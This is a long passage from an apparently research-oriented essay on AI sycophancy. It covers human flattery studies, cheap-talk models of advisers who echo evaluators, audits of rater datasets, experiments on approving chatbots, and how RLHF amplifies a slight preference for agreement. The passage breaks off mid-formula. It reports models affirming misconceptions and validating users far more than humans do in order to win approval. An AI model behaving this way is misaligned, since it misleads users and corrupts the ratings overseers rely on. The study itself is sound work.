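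Flattery worked better for directors who had thought more about common ground. Those who thought about it most were nearly three times as likely to receive a recommendation as those who thought about it an average amount. Directors did this most before meeting someone unlike themselves, which is also when it helped most. According to The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, the directors' liking and admiration for their high-status colleagues rose sharply just before the meetings, and those colleagues found them likeable.

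This is a large effect, but nobody assigned the directors to think about common ground. Those who did may also have been more ambitious, more socially able or better at preparing in general. The study therefore doesn't show that thinking about shared interests would triple a randomly chosen director's chances.

### The position of a trained model

A language model in preference training depends on its raters more completely than an employee depends on a boss, because the raters' choices determine how it will write afterward. But the dilemma probably restrains the model much less than it restrains the employee. This comparison is an inference from experiments on people, none of which involved a trained model or its raters.

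Bosses in *Poisoned Praise* believed that their partner was a student who wanted raffle money. A rater also controls a reward, but the answer comes from a program with no apparent need for anything. If powerful people are suspicious because the speaker visibly depends on them, raters should be fairly trusting. If having power is enough to make people suspicious, raters should discount a model's praise much as the bosses did. Kunstman and colleagues' results cannot settle which explanation is right.

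Raters also usually judge one request at a time. A boss may notice over the years that an employee has agreed with every proposal, including two that contradicted each other. But a rater who sees a model support one user's opinion normally doesn't see it support the opposite opinion for the next user. The slime effect requires a similar comparison, because the onlooker has to know how the person treats people who can't help them.

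A model also loses less when its flattery fails. An employee caught flattering the boss may lose the boss's trust for good, which makes *z* large in the inequality above. When a rater sees through a model's flattery, that answer loses one comparison. The rater doesn't remember the model and hold the incident against its later answers. Flattery that other raters liked still counts in the model's favor.

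For this reason, training removes only the flattery that lowers ratings. Suppose raters prefer a gushing answer to a plain one in 40% of comparisons, and an answer with one well-chosen compliment to a plain one in 55%. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of flattery apart will discourage gushing and encourage the compliment. The assistant doesn't have to work out what makes raters suspicious, as a human flatterer would, because the raters' choices already reflect it. A reward model that can't tell them apart will learn roughly the average, which is 47.5% if both kinds are equally common, and training will slightly discourage both. Training also doesn't guarantee that the remaining flattery will be subtle, as GPT-4o's reply about the gag gift shows.

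A person who pretends to admire someone can give themselves away with a forced smile. The directors in Westphal and Shani's study solved this problem by coming to like their colleagues. The problem hardly arises in text, because a written compliment reads the same whatever produced it.

Jones's third determinant, legitimacy, has no automatic counterpart in a model either. People sometimes hold back from flattery because it embarrasses them, but a model trained only on approval would have no comparable restraint unless raters disliked flattery on principle. Developers can add a substitute by also rewarding accuracy or obedience to written rules, as OpenAI does.

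A serious objection to this is that praise given to everybody arouses little suspicion but, according to Jones and Wortman, also has little effect, because the target takes it for a habit of speech. Raters who have read hundreds of answers that open with "Great question!" may skip over the compliment, in which case weak suspicion would give flattery no advantage. Fogg and Nass's experiment counts against this, since people enjoyed a computer's praise even when they knew it was meaningless. But the participants in 1997 had not spent years with chat assistants that complimented them daily.

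Researchers could test this inference directly by giving two groups of raters the same flattering and plain answers, and telling only one group that the model is trained to win their approval. If visible dependence makes people suspicious, the informed group should choose flattering answers less often. If both groups marked flattery down equally, raters would already be suspicious without being told, and the dilemma would apply to models after all. If both groups liked flattery equally well, dependence would matter less than the experiments on people suggest, and telling raters about it would not help. Researchers could also show some raters a model's replies to users with opposite opinions. If those raters judged the model's agreement no more harshly than raters who saw a single reply, judging answers separately could not be the reason raters tolerate flattery.

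## Economic models of advisers who echo their evaluators

An employee may tell a boss what the boss already believes even if the boss wants the truth and takes no pleasure in agreement. Since the early 1990s, economists have built models in which this happens because the evaluator has little besides their own opinion to judge advice by. Psychologists mostly study how people react to a compliment, while economists also use these models to study what an adviser will say in anticipation of that reaction and what the evaluator should then believe.

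Most of these models involve cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't directly check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey information even when the speaker's and listener's interests partly conflict, but only vaguely. A salesperson on commission might credibly say that one laptop is better than another, but not exactly how much better.

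Economists look for an equilibrium, a situation in which neither the speaker nor the listener would gain by changing only their own behavior. Cheap talk always has at least one, in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it. It is harder to find out when an equilibrium with useful advice also exists.

### Pay for agreeing with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that a firm can turn its employees into yes-men by trying to make them work hard. The economist Robin Hanson summarizes the model in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can investigate, and working harder makes the employee's estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate of the same number, and nobody will ever learn the right answer.

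The boss wants to reward careful work but can only compare the employee's estimate with their own. This is a reasonable test at first, because a careless estimate will usually be further from the boss's than a careful one. An employee who knows nothing about the boss's opinion does best by estimating the number as accurately as possible. But an employee who can find out what the boss thinks will earn more by reporting something closer to that, so the boss ends up paying to hear their own opinion.

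Stronger incentives therefore produce more effort and less honesty. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers have no reason to conform. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. Conformity therefore depends on how workers are paid, and subjective evaluation doesn't make it inevitable.

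Asking a rater to pick the better of two answers resembles a contest for promotion. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins found that such contests turn employees into yes-men when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later. Both conditions seem common when someone asks a chat assistant about a plan they already like.

Hanson objects that Prendergast's model implies bosses should keep their opinions to themselves, while real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. In the model, a boss who reveals an opinion before the employee starts work loses the only available test of that work. Hanson suggests that real bosses may be displaying dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who will think badly of a manager whose subordinates disagree. Users of chat assistants also reveal their opinions, because it is hard to ask about a plan without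 showing what one thinks of it.

### A worked example

Suppose an adviser must say whether a business plan will succeed or fail, and both outcomes are equally likely. The evaluator's own view is right 70% of the time and the adviser's is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The adviser also sees a cue, such as the wording of the question, that correctly indicates the evaluator's view 90% of the time. The evaluator approves of advice that matches their own view.

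An honest adviser, who reports their own view, wins approval when the adviser and the evaluator are both right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or both wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), which is 62% of the time. An adviser who repeats the cue about the evaluator's view wins approval whenever the cue is correct, which is 90% of the time.

The echo is accurate when the evaluator is right and the cue correctly indicates the evaluator's view (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), or when the evaluator is wrong and a misleading cue leads the adviser to the right answer (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

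| Strategy | Wins approval | Is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Report one's own view | 62% | 80% |
| Echo the cue | 90% | 66% |

Now suppose that in a share *p* of cases somebody finds out whether the plan succeeded and rewards the adviser for accuracy. In the rest, approval decides the reward. Honesty pays better when

0.80 *p* + 0.62 (1 − *p*) > 0.66 *p* + 0.90 (1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 0.14 *p* > 0.28 (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two thirds. Echoing raises approval by 28 points but lowers accuracy by only 14, so the reward must depend on truth more than twice as often as on approval.

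Larger rewards in verified cases can make up for rare verification. If the reward is ten times as large in a verified case as in an unverified one, the condition becomes 1.4 *p* > 0.28 (1 − *p*), and *p* only has to be above one sixth. If it is *k* times as large, the threshold is 2/(2 + *k*). This assumes that the adviser can't tell in advance which cases someone will verify. An adviser who could tell would be honest in those cases and echo the evaluator in the rest.

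The adviser's dishonesty comes mostly from having a cue about the evaluator's opinion. Without one, the adviser's best guess at that opinion is the adviser's own, which matches it 62% of the time, so even an adviser who cares only about approval will be honest. Once a cue is more than 62% reliable, echoing it wins more approval than honesty does.

An adviser who knows less than the evaluator can give better advice by echoing them. If the adviser's own view were right only 60% of the time, repeating the cue would raise accuracy to 66%. Agreement therefore counts against an adviser only when the adviser knew better.

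### Advisers who want to look honest or competent

Prendergast's employee conforms for money, but the adviser in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) may lie even though they want exactly what the listener wants. For example, an investor consults a financial adviser about a stock. A good adviser shares the investor's interests, while a bad one has surplus stock to sell and always wants the investor to buy more. The investor doesn't know which kind this adviser is. After acting on the advice, the investor sees how the stock performed, revises their opinion of the adviser and asks for advice again.

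Bad advisers say "buy" more often than good ones do, so saying "buy" makes any adviser look worse. Suppose an investor initially thinks there is a 50% chance the adviser is good, the adviser's information is right 75% of the time, and a bad adviser always says "buy." By Morris's formulas, if the adviser recommends the stock and it falls, the investor's confidence that the adviser is good drops to 20%. If the stock rises, confidence still drops, to 43%, even though the recommendation was right.

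A good adviser who wants to be believed next time is therefore tempted to say "don't buy" about a stock that looks promising. If future advice matters enough compared with today's, the investor knows that even a good adviser would avoid saying "buy," and so learns nothing useful from hearing "don't buy." An adviser who cares more about seeming honest can thus leave the listener knowing less. Morris notes that this concern can also do good by restraining bad advisers and helping the listener identify them.

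The result depends on the listener suspecting a bias in one known direction. A user who thinks some advisers are hostile will hold even correct criticism against an adviser, which encourages advisers to agree. If the user instead suspects flattery, praise will count against an adviser, and a good one might withhold deserved praise. Morris's model therefore explains flattery only when the user suspects hostility. The result also weakens if the adviser can prove what they know or likes telling the truth.

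*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants to seem well informed. The evaluator judges the expert's accuracy from the expert's report and what later happened. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that even with this check, the expert typically does not want to report truthfully, and that in equilibrium experts can credibly convey only part of what they know.

Suppose everyone thinks a bill has a 10% chance of becoming law, and an analyst whose information is right 80% of the time receives information that it will pass. Bayes' rule raises the chance to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. That information is valuable, but an analyst who predicts that the bill will pass will still look wrong 69% of the time. The safer prediction is that it will fail, as everyone already expected. A listener who understands this learns nothing from the prediction and still puts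 the chance at 10%.

In *Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier version of the theory, the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, however finely graded the expert's knowledge is. The expert can therefore convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. In a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, which supports part of the theory.

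In the worked example, checking outcomes restores honesty partly because success and failure are equally likely beforehand. When one outcome is much more likely, rewarding correct predictions also rewards repeating what people already expect. The evaluator would then have to ask for probabilities, or reward surprising predictions more when they come true.

### What a rational evaluator makes of praise

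A rational evaluator discounts agreement according to how often the adviser would have agreed anyway. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example thinks the plan will succeed, and the adviser agrees. If the adviser is honest, the evaluator's confidence should rise from 70% to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%. If the adviser echoes the cue, it should stay at 70%, because the adviser has only repeated what the evaluator thinks. An evaluator who believes that half of advisers are honest and half echo the cue should end up about 78% confident.

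Disagreement is more informative about the adviser. Honest advisers contradict the evaluator 38% of the time, while echoing advisers do so only 10% of the time, when they misread the cue. If the two kinds are equally common, an adviser who disagrees has a 79% chance (0.38/0.48) of being honest. An evaluator looking for honest advisers should therefore value disagreement, even though the evaluator in the example approves of advisers who agree.

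Praise can survive even when everyone discounts it, because its absence is informative. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and advisers praise every good plan and 80% of the bad ones. Praise then raises the chance that a plan is good only from 50% to 56%, but a plan that gets no praise is certainly bad. An adviser who wants to avoid giving that impression therefore has to include praise. Readers of recommendation letters similarly ignore "excellent" but worry when it is missing.

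If advisers praised every plan, nobody would learn from experience what silence means. As long as readers would take silence for disapproval, every adviser who wants to please would keep praising, so universal praise would be an equilibrium. This extends Morris's reasoning about messages that carry a penalty even when they are true. In such an equilibrium, an evaluator may keep rewarding praise without believing it.

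Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, ran an experiment with 500 students in Lyon to test how far people discount agreement in practice. They grouped each manager with three workers, who answered quiz questions. The manager then gave one worker 10 points and the other two 5 each. Everyone had already rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a proposed carbon tax and the legalization of undocumented immigrants. In one version, workers learned the manager's rating on one of these topics and could change their own before the manager saw it.

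When workers' opinions differed from the manager's, they moved toward the manager's in 56.6% of cases. When payments were random, so that agreement earned nothing, they still did so in 31.6% of cases. The difference of 25 percentage points is a rough measure of how much of the conformity was strategic.

Managers who knew that workers could change their opinions gave less weight to agreement than managers who knew that workers couldn't, as the theory predicts, but they still rewarded it. Prendergast's model doesn't explain this, since a manager can't judge how well someone answers a quiz from their opinion about reggae. Many managers evidently just preferred people who agreed with them. Paying managers according to their workers' scores made them care more about performance, but workers conformed as before.

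### Evaluators who never learn the strategy

Equilibrium discounting requires the evaluator to know how the adviser behaves. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) allows for listeners who don't. In the model, a speaker wants the listener to believe that things are better than they are, and so exaggerates. A sophisticated listener who knows the usual amount of exaggeration can subtract it and recover the truth, while a credulous listener takes the inflated message literally.

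In the worked example, an evaluator who mistakes an echoing adviser for an honest one will follow the advice, believing it is right 80% of the time. It is right only 66% of the time, so the evaluator would do better to rely on their own view, which is right 70% of the time. Whenever the advice agrees with that view, the evaluator becomes 90% confident of something that is still only 70% likely. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental results with the same pattern. When an AI system chose information to fit a user's hypothesis, the user became more confident without getting closer to the truth.

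Users of real assistants seem to include both kinds of listener. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who noticed the flattery, some of whom stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. But participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to return for similar advice. Knowing about the adviser's incentives may not change this. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes credulity as excessive trust that persists even when listeners know about those incentives.

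Raters usually judge one reply at a time and seldom find out whether it was right, so they have little chance to learn an assistant's strategy. A reward model has no chance to learn it and, unless its developers retrain it, will keep giving agreement the same score after the assistant starts agreeing with everybody.

### Selection in place of calculation

The advisers in these models calculate which advice will benefit them, but selection can lead a language model to the same behavior without any such calculation. Suppose that a language model produces one honest answer and one that echoes the cue for each of 1,000 questions like those in the worked example. The two answers agree on 596 questions, so the rater's choice there favors neither strategy. On 342 questions only the echo matches the rater's view, and on 62 only the honest answer does. When the answers differ, a rater who picks the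 matching one chooses the echo more than five times as often as the honest answer, so training will favor echoing.

Preference training adjusts the assistant to the raters, but nothing automatically adjusts the raters to the assistant, as an equilibrium would require. The discounting that limits flattery among rational people may therefore never develop. Prendergast's model fits this situation best, because it requires only that the evaluator can't check the answer and that the adviser has a cue to the evaluator's opinion. In Morris's model, the adviser lies to protect a reputation with one listener over time, which an assistant in preference training doesn't have. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model also depends on reputation, but it fits somewhat better than Morris's if raters give higher scores to answers that sound well informed.

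*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies these ideas directly to language models by treating a model's sampled answers as if they came from strategic respondents with private information. An honest respondent reports that information, and a sycophantic one repeats the user's stated view regardless of it. These are the two strategies in the worked example, and a model can mix them in any proportion. With the example's numbers, a model that echoed half the time would win approval 76% of the time and be accurate 73% of the time. The method assumes strategic respondents, so it is not evidence that language models reason this way.

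*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) puts existing language models into a one-off cheap-talk game and compares what they say with the equilibrium prediction. The models had not been trained in that game. Such a test can show whether a model acts strategically when its interests differ from the listener's, but not whether rewards for approval caused that behavior.

Some echoing may have little to do with approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also adopt claims that a prompt attributes to someone other than the user. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source, whereas a model aiming only to please the user should have sided with the user. The models may be treating whatever appears in the prompt as evidence, as a poorly informed adviser reasonably would. This explanation is less convincing when the model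 is known to be reliable on the question, because an adviser who is right 80% of the time has no good reason to defer to a cue that is right 66% of the time. The paper also leaves open how much of the agreement with users is accommodation, since the user is both the source of the claim and the audience for the answer.

The most developed economic model of preference training, in Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In the model, a rater compares answers from two AI systems. One has the information needed to answer the question, and the other can only produce something plausible. Each system gains only by being chosen, and the rater wants to choose the informed one. The right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale, and the rater has a rough idea of where it is. The rater can therefore reject an answer that is too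 far off, but sometimes both answers are plausible.

Each system's best strategy depends heavily on how the rater breaks those ties. If the rater tosses a coin, the uninformed system does best by giving moderate answers, which are the most likely to seem plausible. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy. If the rater instead tends to choose the more extreme of two plausible answers, meaning the one less likely to fit what the rater knows, moderate answers lose their advantage. The informed system then does best by telling the truth, and the uninformed one spreads its guesses over the whole scale.

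No other rule would help the rater identify the informed system more often. If the rater's rough idea can be off by up to a third of the scale, the rater chooses correctly 74% of the time. Some pandering returns if right answers cluster tightly around the middle, or if one system starts out with a better reputation. A favored system that lacks the information will then stick to safer answers.

Hörner and Onuchic show that comparing answers can support honesty, but not that it will, because their game has many equilibria, including one in which both systems babble. The honest equilibrium requires raters who want only to find the better-informed answer and who lean toward the less expected answer whenever they can't decide. The managers in Lyon instead rewarded agreement, even when they learned nothing about the work from it.

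## What raters reward in AI answers

Researchers have suspected since at least 2021 that people who rate AI answers reward agreement, and that assistants therefore learn to agree with users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference in real ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of rater choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. These included how truthful, empathetic and well written an answer was, and whether it matched the user's beliefs.

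They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature mattered to raters. If *p* is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₃*x*₂₃.

Each *x* is 1 if A has more of a feature than B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal, and each *w* is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

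Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though it was not always the top one. No single feature had a large effect. The strongest, with a weight of 0.24, raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%.

Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the two preferences conflict whenever the user is wrong. Suppose agreement has a weight of 0.24 and truthfulness a made-up weight of 0.16. Given a false answer that agrees with the user and an otherwise equal true one that disagrees, raters would choose the false answer 52% of the time, even though they value truthfulness.

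The regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it cannot show whether raters reward agreement mainly when the user is right.

### Convincing wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user is definitely wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three replies to each. One was a bare correction such as "that doesn't seem right to me," another explained why the user was wrong, and the third agreed persuasively. To make the third as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

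The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a reasonable preference for detail, because the agreement was detailed and the correction was a single dismissive sentence. In a fairer comparison, a correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

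In each comparison, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected a misconception with an explanation and one that agreed with it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions, so the false answers did not flatter them. They probably chose wrongly because they couldn't tell which answer was true. Even raters who don't enjoy agreement can therefore teach a model to agree with mistaken users.

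### Valid and invalid claims

A preference for agreement does little harm if raters show it only when users are right. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked whether this is the case by auditing 41,783 rated examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They kept only conversations in which the user made a claim that an answer could endorse or challenge.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, labeled each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The agreeability gap is the share of comparisons in which the rater preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which the rater preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

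| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

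Raters in all three datasets preferred answers that agreed with valid factual claims, as a developer would want. The datasets differed most on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. An example would be a tenant's claim that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored the more agreeable answer to such claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one.

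Because of results like these, Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that raters simply teach models to flatter. The overall gaps are small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable, in 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 70% in Community Alignment. When one answer was more agreeable, raters chose it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 56% from the earlier regression, although that analysis held other features constant and this one does not. The two studies differ more in how they interpret the preference than in how large they found it to be.

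The same calculation changes the audit's most reassuring result. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 6.4%. The gap is only about two points, but in the other 85% of comparisons, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These percentages matter more for training than the two-point gap, because a reward model learns how to score inappropriate agreement largely from comparisons where only one answer shows it.

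Raters also disliked answers that wrongly contradicted the user. When only one of the two answers did this, Chatbot Arena voters chose that answer 26% of the time and HH-RLHF raters chose it 41% of the time. Part of raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a justified dislike of being corrected when they are right.

Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement with valid claims by 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to criticism and by 13.4 points when the user invited it. When the claim was invalid and the user had invited criticism, voters favored the more challenging answer by 3.5 points.

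Community Alignment's annotators also favored agreement in some cases. Among those in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Both figures come from a few hundred comparisons, but they suggest that sizable preferences in opposite directions can average out to near zero.

### How reliable the grader is

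The audit relies on a language model to judge both the claim and the answer. Three of the researchers labeled 299 answers, and this model matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the model marked inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it probably overcounts such agreement.

Different graders gave noticeably different verdicts. Three models graded the same 28,402 answers, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview found inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30.6%. When graders were asked which answer in a pair was more agreeable, with ties allowed, any two gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time.

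All three nevertheless found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so the direction of the preference is fairly secure. If the graders' mistakes are unrelated to the raters' choices, they push the measured gaps toward zero, and the real preference is somewhat stronger than the table shows. A mistake that the grader shares with the user is worse, because the grader would label a false claim valid and count agreement with it as appropriate.

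The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain because the table's narrower rows can have little more than 100 comparisons each. With 150 comparisons, half of them ties, chance alone could move a gap by about 11 points in either direction. Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is too large to dismiss as chance, but Community Alignment's −2.3 may well reflect no real gap.

### Approval in personal advice

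People who ask for advice often make no checkable claim. They describe what they did and hope to hear that it was reasonable. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers these cases using the idea of "face," the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding anything that would challenge them, such as a direct answer or a question about their assumptions.

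In *ELEPHANT*, 11 language models validated the user in 72% of their replies to advice questions, while humans did so in 22% of theirs. Cheng and colleagues also examined datasets of rater preferences and found that raters reward such behavior. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of that result, the behavior was significantly more common in preferred answers across four datasets, but the differences were small.

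Raters show only a small preference for this behavior, yet models and people differ by 50 percentage points. Either training greatly amplifies that preference, or much of the behavior has another source.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, directly tested whether people like this kind of reply. It first reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans." This appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a rate 1.49 times as high, because the average differences for the paper's three sets of prompts are 48, 51 and 47, which average to 49. The 51 comes from posts where the human rate was zero, so it can't be a relative increase. On ordinary advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 87%, compared with only 58% if the increase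 were relative.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. One of these experiments also varied how human-like the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants talked with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own past.

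The table shows how much approval changed each rating on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
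| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants trusted the approving adviser more and were more willing to consult it again, even though its advice made them less inclined to make peace. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

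Participants rated a reply higher if they thought a person had written it, but approval changed their view of the conflict about as much when they thought an AI had. This fits the older finding that people enjoy flattery from a computer even when they know its source.

These results are strong evidence that people prefer approval to disapproval, but weaker evidence about what raters do in preference training. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas a rater comparing two answers may see criticism in one that the other leaves out. The experiments also had no neutral reply, partly because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. They therefore cannot show whether people would prefer excessive approval to an answer that praises some of their conduct and questions the rest.

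Some of the approval in the third experiment may have been deserved, because nobody had established that the participants were wrong. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* explains that the researchers asked about ambiguous situations so that participants' views could change.

### Raters as targets and bystanders

In the experiments on human flattery, bystanders were more suspicious of it than its targets were. A rater can be in either position, depending on how a company collects its ratings.

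Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers in their own conversations, so they are the targets of any ingratiation. The crowdworkers who judged replies to misconceptions were bystanders, because someone else held the mistaken belief. HH-RLHF's raters fall between the two if they chose as though they had written the requests. Community Alignment's annotators are harder to classify, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the dataset's design may have led them to think more about values and less about which answer they personally liked.

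Some participants in the *Science* experiments showed the lack of suspicion typical of targets. They often called the approving chatbot "objective," "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. But people who only imagined being in a conflict preferred approval at least as much as people who discussed their own. Imagining oneself as the target may be enough to produce the effect, or being the target may matter little and people may simply find approving replies pleasant to read. No bystanders judged the same replies, so the experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

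Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more specific reason why it matters who wrote the message. They suggest two ways a rater might come to reward agreement with a false belief. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the belief. Or the rater may hold the same belief and prefer the answer that seems correct, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

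Raters should reward agreement with a mistaken belief most often when they rate answers to their own messages, because someone who writes down a mistaken belief nearly always holds it. Suppose that 30% of the public shares some misconception, and that people who share it choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, while everyone else does so 40% of the time. People rating answers to their own messages would then choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, but random members of the public would choose it only 49% of the time (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40), so agreeing would no longer be an advantage.

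Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models and assistants become more sycophantic when trained on people's ratings of answers to their own messages than when trained on independent ratings. They did not test this. The conjecture matters in practice because ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects users' ratings of answers to their own messages.

The Meta audit gives the conjecture mixed support. As the conjecture predicts, Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims far more than raters in the other two datasets did. But when users made invalid claims and invited criticism, only Chatbot Arena's voters leaned toward the more challenging answer. The gap was −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment.

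Neither comparison isolates the effect of writing the message. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, so the answers differ in many ways besides agreement. It also has the largest share of users who seem closed to criticism, and raters in general favored agreement more in conversations with such users.

A proper test would ask strangers whether they share the beliefs of the people who wrote the messages, then show both groups the same pairs of answers. If strangers who share a belief choose the agreeing answer as often as the writer does, raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs is enough to explain the result. If writers still choose it more often, they are also responding to being the person the answer agrees with, and finding raters who know the right answer would solve only part of the problem.

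## How training amplifies a small preference for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited raters' choices and found that the raters favored inappropriate agreement only slightly, if at all. Shapira and colleagues prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimization can turn even a preference this small into a large change in what a model writes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.

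The analysis starts from the user's stance, the belief or view that a message states or implies. A user can state that climate change is a hoax, or imply it by asking why experts lie about the climate. An answer that endorses a false stance counts as sycophantic, unless the model would have made the same mistake without any hint from the user.

### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a single number, its reward *r*, and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

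*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

where exp(*z*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. The same formula can be written as

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *r*(A) − *r*(B).

The difference between the rewards for answers A and B is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A to B. Equal rewards mean raters are evenly split. A difference of 0.2 means 55% prefer A, 1 means 73%, and 2.2 means 90%.

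The reward model is trained to assign rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, a reward model that learns this perfectly will give the agreeing answer a reward 0.2 higher than the correcting one. Training can therefore amplify the preference even when the reward model is accurate.

### From rewards to behavior

If training simply maximized the average reward, even the slightest preference among raters would determine what the model writes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one of which 51% of raters prefer. A model that maximizes reward will write that answer every time.

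Developers prevent this by penalizing the model for moving away from the model they started with. Training then maximizes

average reward − (1/*β*) × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

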